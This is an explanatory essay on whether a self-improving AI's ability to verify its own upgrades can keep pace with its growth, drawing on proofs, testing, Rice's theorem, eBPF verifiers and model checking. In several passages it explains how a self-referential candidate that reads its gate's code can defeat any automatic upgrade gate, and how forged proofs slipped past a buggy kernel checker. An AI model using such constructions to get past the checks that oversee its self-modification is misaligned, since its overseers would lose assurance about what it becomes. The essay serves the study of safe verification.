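# Whether an AI's ability to verify itself keeps pace with its growing complexity

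## What does it mean for an AI to check its own upgrades?

Self-verification is when a system uses its own abilities, or tools it builds, to check that its current or next version behaves as intended. This matters most for AI that improves itself, because it must decide whether to switch to each new version it produces. A wrong decision is hard to reverse, since the faulty version then makes the next one. Researchers have been interested in self-improvement since the field began. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) notes that it was one of seven topics listed in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early landmark of AI research.

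People who have thought about AIs that check their own upgrades disagree about whether the checking keeps up as the systems grow. Some expect a smarter system to be better at debugging and proving theorems, so that its checking improves along with everything else. Others expect each round of improvement to produce a larger and stranger system that is harder to check than the last.

### Upgrades, gates and proofs

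An upgrade is any change a system makes to its own code, weights, prompts or tools to perform better. (Weights are the learned numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour; prompts are the written instructions given to a language model.) The gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed upgrade, and it can be very strict or very loose. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving mathematically that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a working system that also rewrites its own code. The company considers the proof requirement impractical, and its system evaluates new versions by their scores on programming tasks.

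A small program makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an AI system has a routine that sorts lists of numbers into ascending order by insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. This is slow on long lists because doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. The system proposes an upgrade to merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and then merges the two. The gate must accept or reject this upgrade.

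To check an upgrade, an AI needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. For sorting, two clauses are enough. The output must be in ascending order, and it must contain exactly the numbers that were in the input, each as many times as before. Without the second clause, a routine that always returns an empty list would pass. Even the full specification doesn't cover speed, which was the reason for the upgrade, so a check that relied on it alone would accept a correct sort that takes a year to finish.

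Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would try them all in about four milliseconds. For twenty numbers, the same machine would need 77 years. For all but very short lists, then, the tester tries a sample and assumes the program handles the rest correctly. Tests on short lists cannot reveal a bug that appears only on long ones. For example, some merge sorts find the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a list of more than about a billion items, that sum can overflow, meaning that it no longer fits in the 32 bits that many programs reserve for a whole number, and the routine fails.

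Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a stated specification for every allowed input. The proof for insertion sort rests mainly on the fact that inserting a number into its right place in an ascending list gives an ascending list with that one number added. An empty list is in order and each insertion keeps the order, so the same few lines of argument prove that the final list is in order, whether it has twenty numbers or a billion. Merge sort needs a different proof, which relies on the fact that merging two ascending lists gives an ascending list of all their numbers, and that the splitting eventually stops because the halves keep getting shorter. The system can therefore keep the old routine's specification but has to redo the proof. The proof holds only for the program as the mathematics describes it. If that description treats whole numbers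 as unlimited in size, the proof won't rule out the overflow fault that the tests also failed to detect.

The last piece is the proof checker, a small program (such as the kernel of Lean, Rocq or Isabelle) that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. The check is the same whether a mathematician, an AI or a blind search found the proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but trust in the result rests on the checker, which can stay small while the system around it grows. This is the main technical reason for optimism about self-verification.

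A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad upgrade and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. A gate that tests the new sort on a thousand random lists is complete, because a correct sort always passes, but it is unsound. A gate that demands a proof within an hour is sound, as far as its specification goes, but incomplete, because it rejects a correct merge sort whenever the system fails to find the proof in time.

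### The view that checking keeps pace

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving software, made the best-known early case for the hopeful view. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether such systems would still behave as intended after many generations of changes, and he answered with an argument from economics. An agent with circular preferences might prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will burn fuel driving in a loop and end up no better off. Evolution removes faults like this only in situations that actually arise. A system that can inspect its own design can look for faults before any situation exposes them, and it has a reason to remove them. Omohundro concluded that self-improvement pushes all kinds of systems, including neural networks,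 towards a single architecture, the rational agent of economic theory, with explicit goals and beliefs.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) raised the worry that someone who understands today's version of a system might not understand the improved one. He replied that successive versions would converge on rational agency. That describes the general shape of later versions but leaves open whether any particular change contains a bug, since an agent with perfectly ordered preferences can still write a merge sort that overflows.

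In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture on "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro argued that an AI would have reason to be careful about changing itself. A more efficient algorithm benefits every action the system takes afterwards, but a change that subtly alters its goals does harm for just as long. He therefore expected systems to build a detailed model of themselves and deliberate carefully before making changes. He also expected them to spell out goals that their programmers had left implicit in the code, because later versions would also make modifications and would need something to judge them against. The system would thus have a motive to write its own specification and to check changes strictly before accepting them.

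Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, defined a self-improving system as one with formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware underneath, so that it can reason about a change before making it. New code would come from what he called software synthesis. The synthesiser receives a precise problem, the probabilities of the various inputs and a description of the machine, and should return provably correct code that runs as fast as possible on average. For the sorting routine, it would take the two-clause specification and statistics on the lists that usually turn up, and return a sort already proved correct. Omohundro's theoretical model for this was a 2002 algorithm by Marcus Hutter, which runs the best method it has so far while searching for a proof that another is better. On large enough problems, it comes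 within a factor of five of the fastest method. Omohundro granted that Hutter's result was not directly practical, and that nobody had yet built a self-improving system in his sense.

He had a low opinion of the alternative. While he was helping develop a parallel programming language, fifteen researchers and graduate students looked over the same 30 or so lines of code for about six months before anyone noticed a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in a particular order. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates an advantage of proof, which has to cover every possible order of events, while human readers are bad at imagining them all.

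The argument gives a system a motive to verify its upgrades but does not show that it would have the resources to do so, and Omohundro's own economic reasoning leaves room for doubt. In the 2008 lecture he said that a system would eliminate its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. At Stanford he explained that thinking about one's own thinking has to stop once acting is worth more than further thought. The same rule applies to checking, so a rational system may reasonably settle for tests when an upgrade is valuable and proving it sound would take a lot of resources. The hopeful view therefore also has to assume that proofs stay practical as the system grows, which the theory of rational agents does not establish.

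### The view that checking falls behind

Checking can be harder than building without falling further behind as ability grows. A programmers' proverb from Brian Kernighan and P. J. Plauger's 1970s handbook, *The Elements of Programming Style*, holds that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program, so anyone who writes the cleverest code they can will be unable to debug it. Taken literally, this means that a programmer with a skill of 10 can write programs of difficulty 10 but debug only those up to difficulty 5. With a skill of 100, they can debug programs up to difficulty 50. The ratio is still two, so a system could keep debugging its own work indefinitely if it never wrote at more than half its ability. Checking would fall steadily further behind only if the ratio grew.

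The phrase "complexity barrier" goes back to John von Neumann, who held that machines below a critical level of complexity build ever poorer machines, while those above it can build machines more complex than themselves. Hall mentions the barrier only once, while arguing for self-improvement, as something von Neumann hoped machines could get past.

The sceptical position that Hall examines is also called the "bootstrap fallacy". It holds that it is a mistake to think any machine could go on improving itself without limit. Its supporters cited half a century of learning programs that started well and then stalled, most often Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. They also argued that chimpanzees learn, yet will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. A third argument concerned inductive bias, the built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that any learner needs. A stronger bias speeds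 up learning but narrows the range of what can be learned.

Hall weighed all this and came down on the other side. The argument he found most compelling was the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, die, and get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole has no visible ceiling, and anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that works like a community of scientists. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible and that at least one example of it already exists. His reservation was about speed. The process would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and early versions would be incomplete and full of bugs, so any takeoff would be slower than some writers feared. (He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which has aged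 badly.)

Hall was writing about learning and said little about verification, so his work is at best indirect evidence for either side. His example still applies to some extent. Science recovers from one person's blind spot because other people have different ones. An AI that checks its upgrades with many copies of itself gets much less of this protection, since the copies start out with the same blind spots.

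Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled the fullest early list of reasons for doubt. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes obstacles of very different strength. Two of them rest on theorems. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for any nontrivial property of what programs do, and Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Neither theorem depends on a system's size, so neither can show by itself that checking gets worse as a system grows. The practical obstacles are more relevant to that question.

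One difficulty is that "better" has no single meaning. If the old version is stronger at chess and the new one at poker, a check on upgrades needs some way to weigh one against the other. It would also need tests for intelligence above the system's own level, which Yampolskiy calls an unsolved problem. He takes another difficulty from Hugo de Garis, which is that no higher part of the system can evaluate changes to the parts that evaluate all the others.

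Errors can also build up slowly. Bugs that do no harm at present are very hard to detect, and Yampolskiy compares them to mutations, which accumulate over generations until something breaks. The overflowing merge sort is a bug of this kind. It could sit in the system for years without consequence, until a later version used it to rank a few billion test results inside the gate. From then on, an unreliable gate would be checking every upgrade. Yampolskiy lists mistakes in evaluating future generations among the possible outcomes.

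Yampolskiy's boldest suggestion, the "Munchausen obstacle", is that a system may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it becomes more complex. A squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain, and a system that starts out able to analyse itself completely might lose that ability by improving. He uses "complexity barrier" here to mean the difficulty of self-understanding, and in that sense the phrase fits the pessimistic camp. He offers the idea as a possibility and gives no measurements. A companion argument is that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. That is an obstacle to complete self-simulation, but verification often requires much less, as with the proof for insertion sort, which doesn't involve running the program on any list.

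A proof of safety applies only to the code it was written for, so every rewrite needs a new proof. Yampolskiy concedes, however, that re-proving slightly modified code is probably easier than starting from scratch.

### The pace condition

Both camps make claims about rates of growth, and they would have to agree on the pace condition, which requires checking capacity to grow at least as fast as the work needed to check the growing system.

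Suppose the work needed to check a system of size S is proportional to S^a, where the exponent a describes how steeply the work grows with size. If the system can check each part separately, a is about 1, and doubling the number of parts doubles the work. If it must check every part against every other, a is about 2, and going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of pairs to check from 45 to 190.

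Now let size double every d months, so that after m months it has grown by a factor of 2^(m/d). The cost has then grown by that factor raised to the power a, which is 2^(am/d), and so it doubles every d/a months. If checking capacity doubles every t months, it has grown by 2^(m/t). Dividing the second by the first gives the change in capacity relative to cost:

2^(m/t) ÷ 2^(am/d) = 2^(m(1/t − a/d))

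This holds steady or rises only if 1/t is at least a/d, which is the same as saying that t is at most d/a.

The figures in the following table are invented. They are based on capacity doubling every two months (t = 2) and therefore growing 64-fold in a year.

| Size doubles every (d) | Exponent (a) | Cost doubles every (d/a) | Cost after a year | Capacity relative to cost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
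| 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 months | 16 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 months | 16 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 | 1.5 months | 256 times | one quarter |

Verification falls behind only in the last row, which combines fast growth with an unfavourable exponent. Either alone would have been harmless. The failure is gradual because capacity relative to need halves every six months. A system that began with sixteen times the capacity it needed would run short only after two years, and its record would show no failures until then.

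The condition can also be used to limit how fast the system grows. With t = 2 and a = 2, checking keeps up as long as size takes at least four months to double. If a strict gate blocks every unchecked upgrade, a shortage of checking capacity delays upgrades and slows growth until checking catches up. Waiting helps only if capacity grows with time, for instance because new hardware arrives. If capacity grows only through the upgrades themselves, checking keeps up only if each doubling of size multiplies capacity by at least 2^a, however long the doubling takes.

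The formula assumes that verification effort grows as a power of the system's size. If effort instead doubled with every fixed amount of added code, which is roughly what the Munchausen obstacle would mean, no constant t would let verification keep up with a system whose size keeps doubling. The real values of a and t have to be measured. Labour records from large verified programs can help estimate a, and AI's recent progress at writing proofs can help estimate t.

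### Cost, coverage and missed errors

So far "keeping pace" has meant that the system has enough computing power to run its checks. That sense underlies Kernighan and Plauger's remark and is the easiest to measure, but a system can satisfy it while the checks become worthless. Suppose the gate runs a million different tests on every new sorting routine. For lists of ten different numbers, that covers more than a quarter of all possible orders. For lists of twenty, it covers less than one part in a trillion. Each test takes only slightly more computation on the longer lists, but the coverage, meaning the share of possible behaviour that the gate tests, falls to almost nothing.

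Coverage can also mislead. A proof of the two-clause specification covers every possible list, but it will not reveal a fault in something the specification omits, such as running time. A small sample of tests may be enough if the inputs that cause failures are also the most common ones.

The rate of undetected errors is closest to what people care about, but it depends on the denominator. In another invented example, a system grows from 1,000 lines of code to 10,000 while its checking improves, so that it misses one fault per thousand lines instead of two. The rate has halved, but the number of hidden faults has risen from two to ten. Even the total is an imperfect measure for a system that improves itself, because a fault in a seldom-used sorting routine causes one bad answer, while a fault in the gate can let in any number of other faults.

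## Does Rice's theorem rule out self-verification?

Rice's theorem rules out a gate that, across all possible upgrades, accepts every good one and rejects every bad one. It still allows a gate that rejects every bad upgrade along with some good ones. The dispute is over how much is lost by rejecting those good upgrades.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If there were one, D, a programmer could write a program G that takes the text of another program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If D answers "halts", G loops forever, and if D answers "runs forever", G stops. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what D answers,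 so D is wrong about G.

It is easier to confirm that a program halts than that it runs forever. Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it stop, but watching a program run for a year does not prove that it will never stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this difference to rules that an AI's programs might have to obey. If the rule is never to perform a forbidden operation, running the program will eventually expose any violation, but no procedure can confirm every program that complies. If the rule is that every request must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm all the programs that comply or all the programs that violate it.

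In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about halting to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof turns a question about halting into a question about the property. For example, suppose the property is sorting lists correctly. Given any program M and input w, we can write a routine that receives a list, runs M on w, discards the result and then merge sorts the list. The routine sorts every list correctly if M halts on w, and never starts sorting if M runs forever. A procedure that could decide for every program whether it sorts correctly could therefore also decide whether M halts on w, and Turing had shown that no procedure can do that for every M and w.

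The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, or to questions with a step limit. *Rice's Theorem*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps.

### An upgrade that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a system that upgrades itself. It treats the current system p and the proposed replacement q as programs and gives each a score J. In the simplest version, J(p) is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and 0 otherwise, including when p never halts. The replacement q is an improvement if J(q) is greater than J(p). The gate is a procedure V(p, q) that always halts and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

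Their Theorem 1 states that no gate is both sound and complete. To prove it, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now write a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate. On the input 0, q runs V(p, q) to find out what the gate decides about q itself, and then behaves as follows:

- if V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0;
- if V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that q can run the gate on its own text. (A simple example of such self-reference is a "quine", a program that prints its own source code.) If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and its score is 0, so the gate is unsound because it has accepted something that is no improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and its score is 1, so the gate is incomplete because it has rejected a real improvement. Every gate that always halts has a candidate like this.

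The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, since for a fixed p, whether q is an improvement depends only on q's behaviour. Their version also gives an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, which is useful because a system that proposes its own upgrades may well have access to its gate's code. Hiding the code makes such a candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists.

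### Searching, flipping coins and setting a time limit

A system could improve itself by searching a list of proposals for one that works, without classifying every possible upgrade. Theorem 2 shows that this easier task is also impossible if the search must always finish and must work for every list, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the list. To work, the search must return only improvements, and must return one whenever the list contains any.

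To defeat it, Moser and colleagues build a list whose first entry is a new candidate q and whose other entries are all copies of the current system p. As before, p scores 0. The program q runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it does not. If the searcher picks q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p. If the searcher does not pick q, then q scores 1, so the list contains an improvement and the searcher must return one, but the other entries are all copies of p.

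A gate cannot get around Theorem 1 by flipping coins, even though q cannot predict the flips. Proposition 1 covers gates that flip coins and are allowed some mistakes, provided they accept each improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. Since such a gate halts however the coins fall, only finitely many sequences of flips are possible for a given pair p and q. A program that flips no coins can therefore try them all, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a human.

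A time limit does change the result. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on the input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the searcher considers only the first B proposals and allows a fixed number of steps for generating each one. It can then run every proposal for T steps and return the first with a higher J_T than the current system. Theorem 3 states that this search always finishes, returns only improvements in J_T, and finds an improvement if the B proposals include one and each is generated within its step limit. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also prove that no algorithm recognises improvements in general, and likewise limit their system's simulations of itself to a fixed number of steps.

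The self-referential candidate fails here because it runs the searcher inside itself, and the searcher takes more than T steps. The candidate therefore can't finish within T steps, so its bounded score is 0 and the searcher correctly rejects it. Without the limit, however, the candidate's simulation would show that rejection and the candidate would output 1, so the searcher has missed an improvement under the original score J. The guarantee therefore covers only the bounded score, and Moser and colleagues also construct a series of accepted upgrades in which the bounded score rises while the true score falls. Running every proposal up to the limit can also take a great deal of computation.

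### Does the stronger claim follow?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", where narrow AI means a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. It starts from Rice's theorem, then tries to rebut the objection that the theorem doesn't apply to real computers because they are finite.

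For this it uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem concerns statements in first-order logic, the language of "for all" and "there exists", and finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the statements that are true in every finite structure. His proof also relies on the halting problem. If a program halts, its complete run fits into a finite grid with time along one side and memory cells along the other. For any program M, a logician can write a statement that is true only of a grid recording a halting run of M. If M never halts, no such grid exists, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all such truths would therefore confirm every case of a program running forever, which no algorithm can do.

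Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can, in principle, check one fixed finite machine by going through all its possibilities, but objects that a system that modifies itself could turn into any finite configuration, so its safety certificate would have to cover every such configuration.

Such a certificate may still exist. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a complete list of universal truths, but many individual ones have easy proofs. For example, every finite ranking without ties has someone in last place, and the correctness proof for insertion sort covers lists of every finite length. The system's designer needs to prove only one such statement, and the theorem doesn't show that this one is unprovable.

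The argument about self-modification has the same gap. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next, and assumes, among other things, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Theorem 7 then shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next step will preserve its safety status. This correctly applies Rice's theorem. But Gumbau Mezquita concludes in Corollary 4 that a system can have a lasting certificate only if its behaviour eventually stops changing, and a small counterexample shows that this is false.

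Let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input. Each new version first runs the old version on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the new version loops forever. Otherwise, it runs the old version on the input it was given and returns the answer plus one. This rule turns the program that always returns 0, which is safe, into an unsafe one, and it also meets the theorem's other conditions. But if the first version always returns 1, the next always returns 2, the one after that always returns 3, and so on. No two of these versions behave alike, yet a single short proof by induction shows that they all halt on every input.

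Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors can't help, because anything able to audit a general system must itself be general and so need its own auditor. A fixed proof checker is an exception, since it can check proofs about programs far more complicated than itself. Another of the paper's theorems concerns verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, which is a fair description of testing but not of proof.

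The paper concedes much of this in its discussion of practice, where it says that Theorem 7 may not apply to a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes, though such a system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The dichotomy holds only if a "general" system must be free to adopt any change, and the paper gives no reason why a very capable AI would need that freedom.

### Building only what comes with a proof

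The standard reply to such arguments is that the theorems concern arbitrary programs, and nobody has to build an arbitrary program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this reply to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues that used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. It compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had assumed that a superintelligent machine might run any program as part of itself, and CSER answered that engineers could design it not to. A system could also run an unproved program in isolation, under a time limit, without making it part of the next version.

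Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, turn the reply into a method for building systems. They propose starting from a finite set of components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This still yields infinitely many systems, all guaranteed to have those properties. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps, for instance by using a counter.

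Melo and colleagues go too far when they write that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. That is true if the input has a fixed length, because a verifier could then try every input, but it fails when inputs can be any length. *Design implement and verify*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a counterexample. Its program takes two numbers, a and b, runs some machine T for a steps, and returns a + b − 1 if T has stopped and a + b if it has not. The program always halts, but it adds correctly only if T runs forever. A designer who forces every program to halt must still ask for a proof that each one meets its specification. The post itself argues that someone building a calculator needs only one program that adds and has no reason to write this one.

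Suppose a gate accepts an upgrade only if it can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that the upgrade is an improvement. Moser and colleagues' candidate q, which outputs 0 if accepted and 1 if rejected, can no longer make the gate unsound. Accepting q would require a valid proof that q is an improvement, but q would not be an improvement if accepted. As long as the rules of proof are reliable, no such proof exists. The gate therefore rejects q, which then outputs 1 and is a genuine improvement, so the gate is sound but incomplete.

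According to Moser and colleagues, any gate that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many improvements. Pérez-Acle shows that some of them need not be very long, since any sound set of checkable rules that takes n bits to write down leaves out a compliant program of about n bits. Mathematicians cannot yet determine whether certain short programs are safe. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unknown in November 2026.

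Few useful upgrades look like that. When Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from deliberately constructed cases, not typical ones. Schmidhuber took the same view of his Gödel machine, a theoretical design that waits for a proof before rewriting itself. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), he answers the objection from Rice's theorem by saying that the machine ignores an improvement whose usefulness is undecidable.

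A gate that relies on statistical evidence may reject far more good changes than a sound verifier would. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a classifier that judges changes by features that safe and unsafe changes partly share. Such a classifier can lower its rate of false acceptances only by rejecting more good changes. In one calculation, the gate faces a million proposals and has a total risk budget of one false acceptance. The best possible classifier would then accept about 87 good changes, while a sound verifier that recognised half of them would accept about 500,000. In practice, a verifier may not recognise half. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens's verifier accepted 35% of safe changes, and its soundness depended on estimated bounds.

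### What a language of halting programs costs

Programmers work under such a restriction in Lean and Rocq, which are programming languages as well as proof checkers. By default, Rocq accepts a function that calls itself only if its automatic check can confirm that the calls end. Insertion sort passes because each call works on the previous call's list with one item removed. The usual merge sort calls itself on two halves of the list, and the check doesn't recognise these as smaller. The programmer has to supply a short proof that they are, or write the function differently.

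A language in which every program halts also can't contain its own interpreter, meaning a program that runs any other program in the language and returns its output. If it could, a programmer could write a program that takes any program's text, runs that program with the text as input, and adds one to the output. Given its own text, this program would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns, which is impossible. An AI written entirely in such a language therefore couldn't simulate every possible successor to the end. It could still run each one for a limited number of steps, and it could check proofs about all of them, because checking a proof always finishes.

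The Linux operating system is a large practical example. Users can load small programs written in a format called eBPF into its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. Before the kernel runs such a program, its verifier must establish that the program halts on every input and uses memory safely. Some safe programs fail this check. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one that stores two records in an 800-byte block of memory. The first is u bytes long, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and can be up to 800 − u bytes long, so it never goes past byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second record's starting position and length separately. Because each can be as large as 800, it calculates that the record might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

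*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 cases in which developers of popular eBPF projects changed the code of a safe program to get it past the verifier. In 27 of them, the developers had to break up a program that exceeded the verifier's limits on size and complexity. The team behind BMC, which speeds up a widely used data store, had to split its code into seven programs.

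Proofs can allow the kernel to accept some of the safe programs that the restriction rules out. In newer systems, when the verifier can't establish that a step is safe, software outside the kernel looks for a proof, and a checker inside the kernel checks it. For the 800-byte program, a proof of 33 steps is enough. Cai and colleagues report that the kernel now accepts thousands of safe programs that it used to reject because of such proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) recommend the same arrangement for advanced AI, with the AI writing the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

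This approach depends on the checker being correct. The kernel's checker was about five thousand lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs while describing it mathematically. It skipped some proof steps, and some of its algebraic rules were wrong. An attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted, so the kernel's safety check was both incomplete and unsound. The researchers' replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof of soundness and runs faster than the original. Its users still have to trust the C compiler, the mathematical model of the kernel's functions, and the part of the verifier that works out what needs proving.

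## How hard is checking when the system is finite?

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern programs with unlimited memory, but every real computer has a fixed number of bits. A machine with n bits can be in at most 2^n states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. Running it for that long therefore settles whether it halts.

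A system with n bits has 2^n possible states, so each extra bit doubles the number. Ten bits give 1,024 states, and three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For one megabyte of memory, the number of states has about two and a half million digits. Engineers call this growth "state explosion." Because of it, a checker that visits states one by one fails the pace condition if the system's size keeps doubling.

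The main question for a finite system is therefore how much computation checking takes. Theorists usually equate feasible problems with the class P, the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. This is the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, the subject of Ladha, Luo and Tian's *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026). The thesis is a rough guide at best because, as Recht (2026) points out in *Galactus the Devourer*, an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as polynomial but would be useless.

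### Checking without listing the states

Model checking is an automatic search for a reachable state that breaks a rule. A symbolic model checker works with formulas that describe whole sets of states. On a 300-bit machine, the formula "bit 1 is off" covers 2^299 states. The checker starts with a formula for the possible starting states, works out a formula for everything the machine can reach in one more step, and repeats until a step adds nothing new. If none of the reachable states breaks the rule, the machine is safe. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used this method on designs with more than 10^20 states. The method works only while the formulas stay small. For circuits that multiply two numbers, the compressed form these tools traditionally use grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

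Abstraction discards detail. If a rule depends only on whether a 32-bit counter is zero, the checker can track two values instead of four billion. The lost detail can cause false alarms, like the eBPF verifier's rejection of the safe 800-byte program. Many model checkers replay each alarm on the full system and, if it is false, restore the missing detail and try again.

The third technique uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and looks for a setting that makes it true. To look for a bug within the first 20 steps of a 100-bit machine, the checker writes a formula with a variable for each bit at the start and after each step, 2,100 in all. The formula is true only when the variables describe a run in which the machine starts correctly, follows its program and breaks a rule. Any setting that makes it true is therefore a complete record of a failure.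 If there is none, the machine is safe for 20 steps, though it may still fail later.

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess values until they reach a contradiction, work out which guesses caused it and add a rule against that combination. If ten guesses caused the contradiction, the new rule eliminates 2^2090 of the 2^2100 possible settings. CDCL solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables but fail on some artificial formulas with only a few hundred.

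### NP and PSPACE

Searching for a bug within 20 steps is a typical problem in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For the question "does any list of twenty numbers make this sorting routine fail?", a failing list is the certificate. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that every problem in NP translates into satisfiability. This holds even for 3-SAT, where the formula is a list of rules that each mention at most three variables. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists.

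A gate usually has to establish the opposite, that no list makes the routine fail. That problem is in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates. Here the certificate is a failing list, which proves the routine wrong, but there may be no comparably short proof that the routine is right.

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input's length, however long it takes. Suppose a 64-bit machine counts up from zero and breaks a rule only when every bit is on. At a billion steps a second, it reaches the fault after 585 years, and a full record of the run would be far too long to store. A checker can find out whether such a run exists using only a few thousand bits, though it would take far too long to be practical. To test whether state B is reachable from state A within 2^64 steps, it tries every possible halfway state M.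 For each one, it tests whether M is reachable from A within 2^63 steps and then, reusing the same memory, whether B is reachable from M within 2^63. Each of these tests splits in half again. The splitting goes 64 levels deep, and each level stores only one halfway state.

| Question | What would settle it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does some input of a given length make the program fail? | The failing input | NP |
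| Is there a proof of at most k lines that the program is correct? | The proof | NP |
| Do two circuits agree on every input? | A disagreement settles "no", but "yes" may have no short certificate | coNP |
| Can an n-bit machine ever reach a forbidden state? | A run that may be too long to write down | PSPACE |

Some basic questions about neural networks are also NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP.

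### Why finding a proof is harder than checking it

Suppose each line of a proof could continue in ten ways. Finding a particular 20-line proof could then mean searching through 10^20 candidates, but checking it means reading only twenty lines. An upgraded AI can therefore use all its new ability to search for proofs and keep the old checker. If P equalled NP, even the search would take little compute in theory. The theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a program could then efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long.

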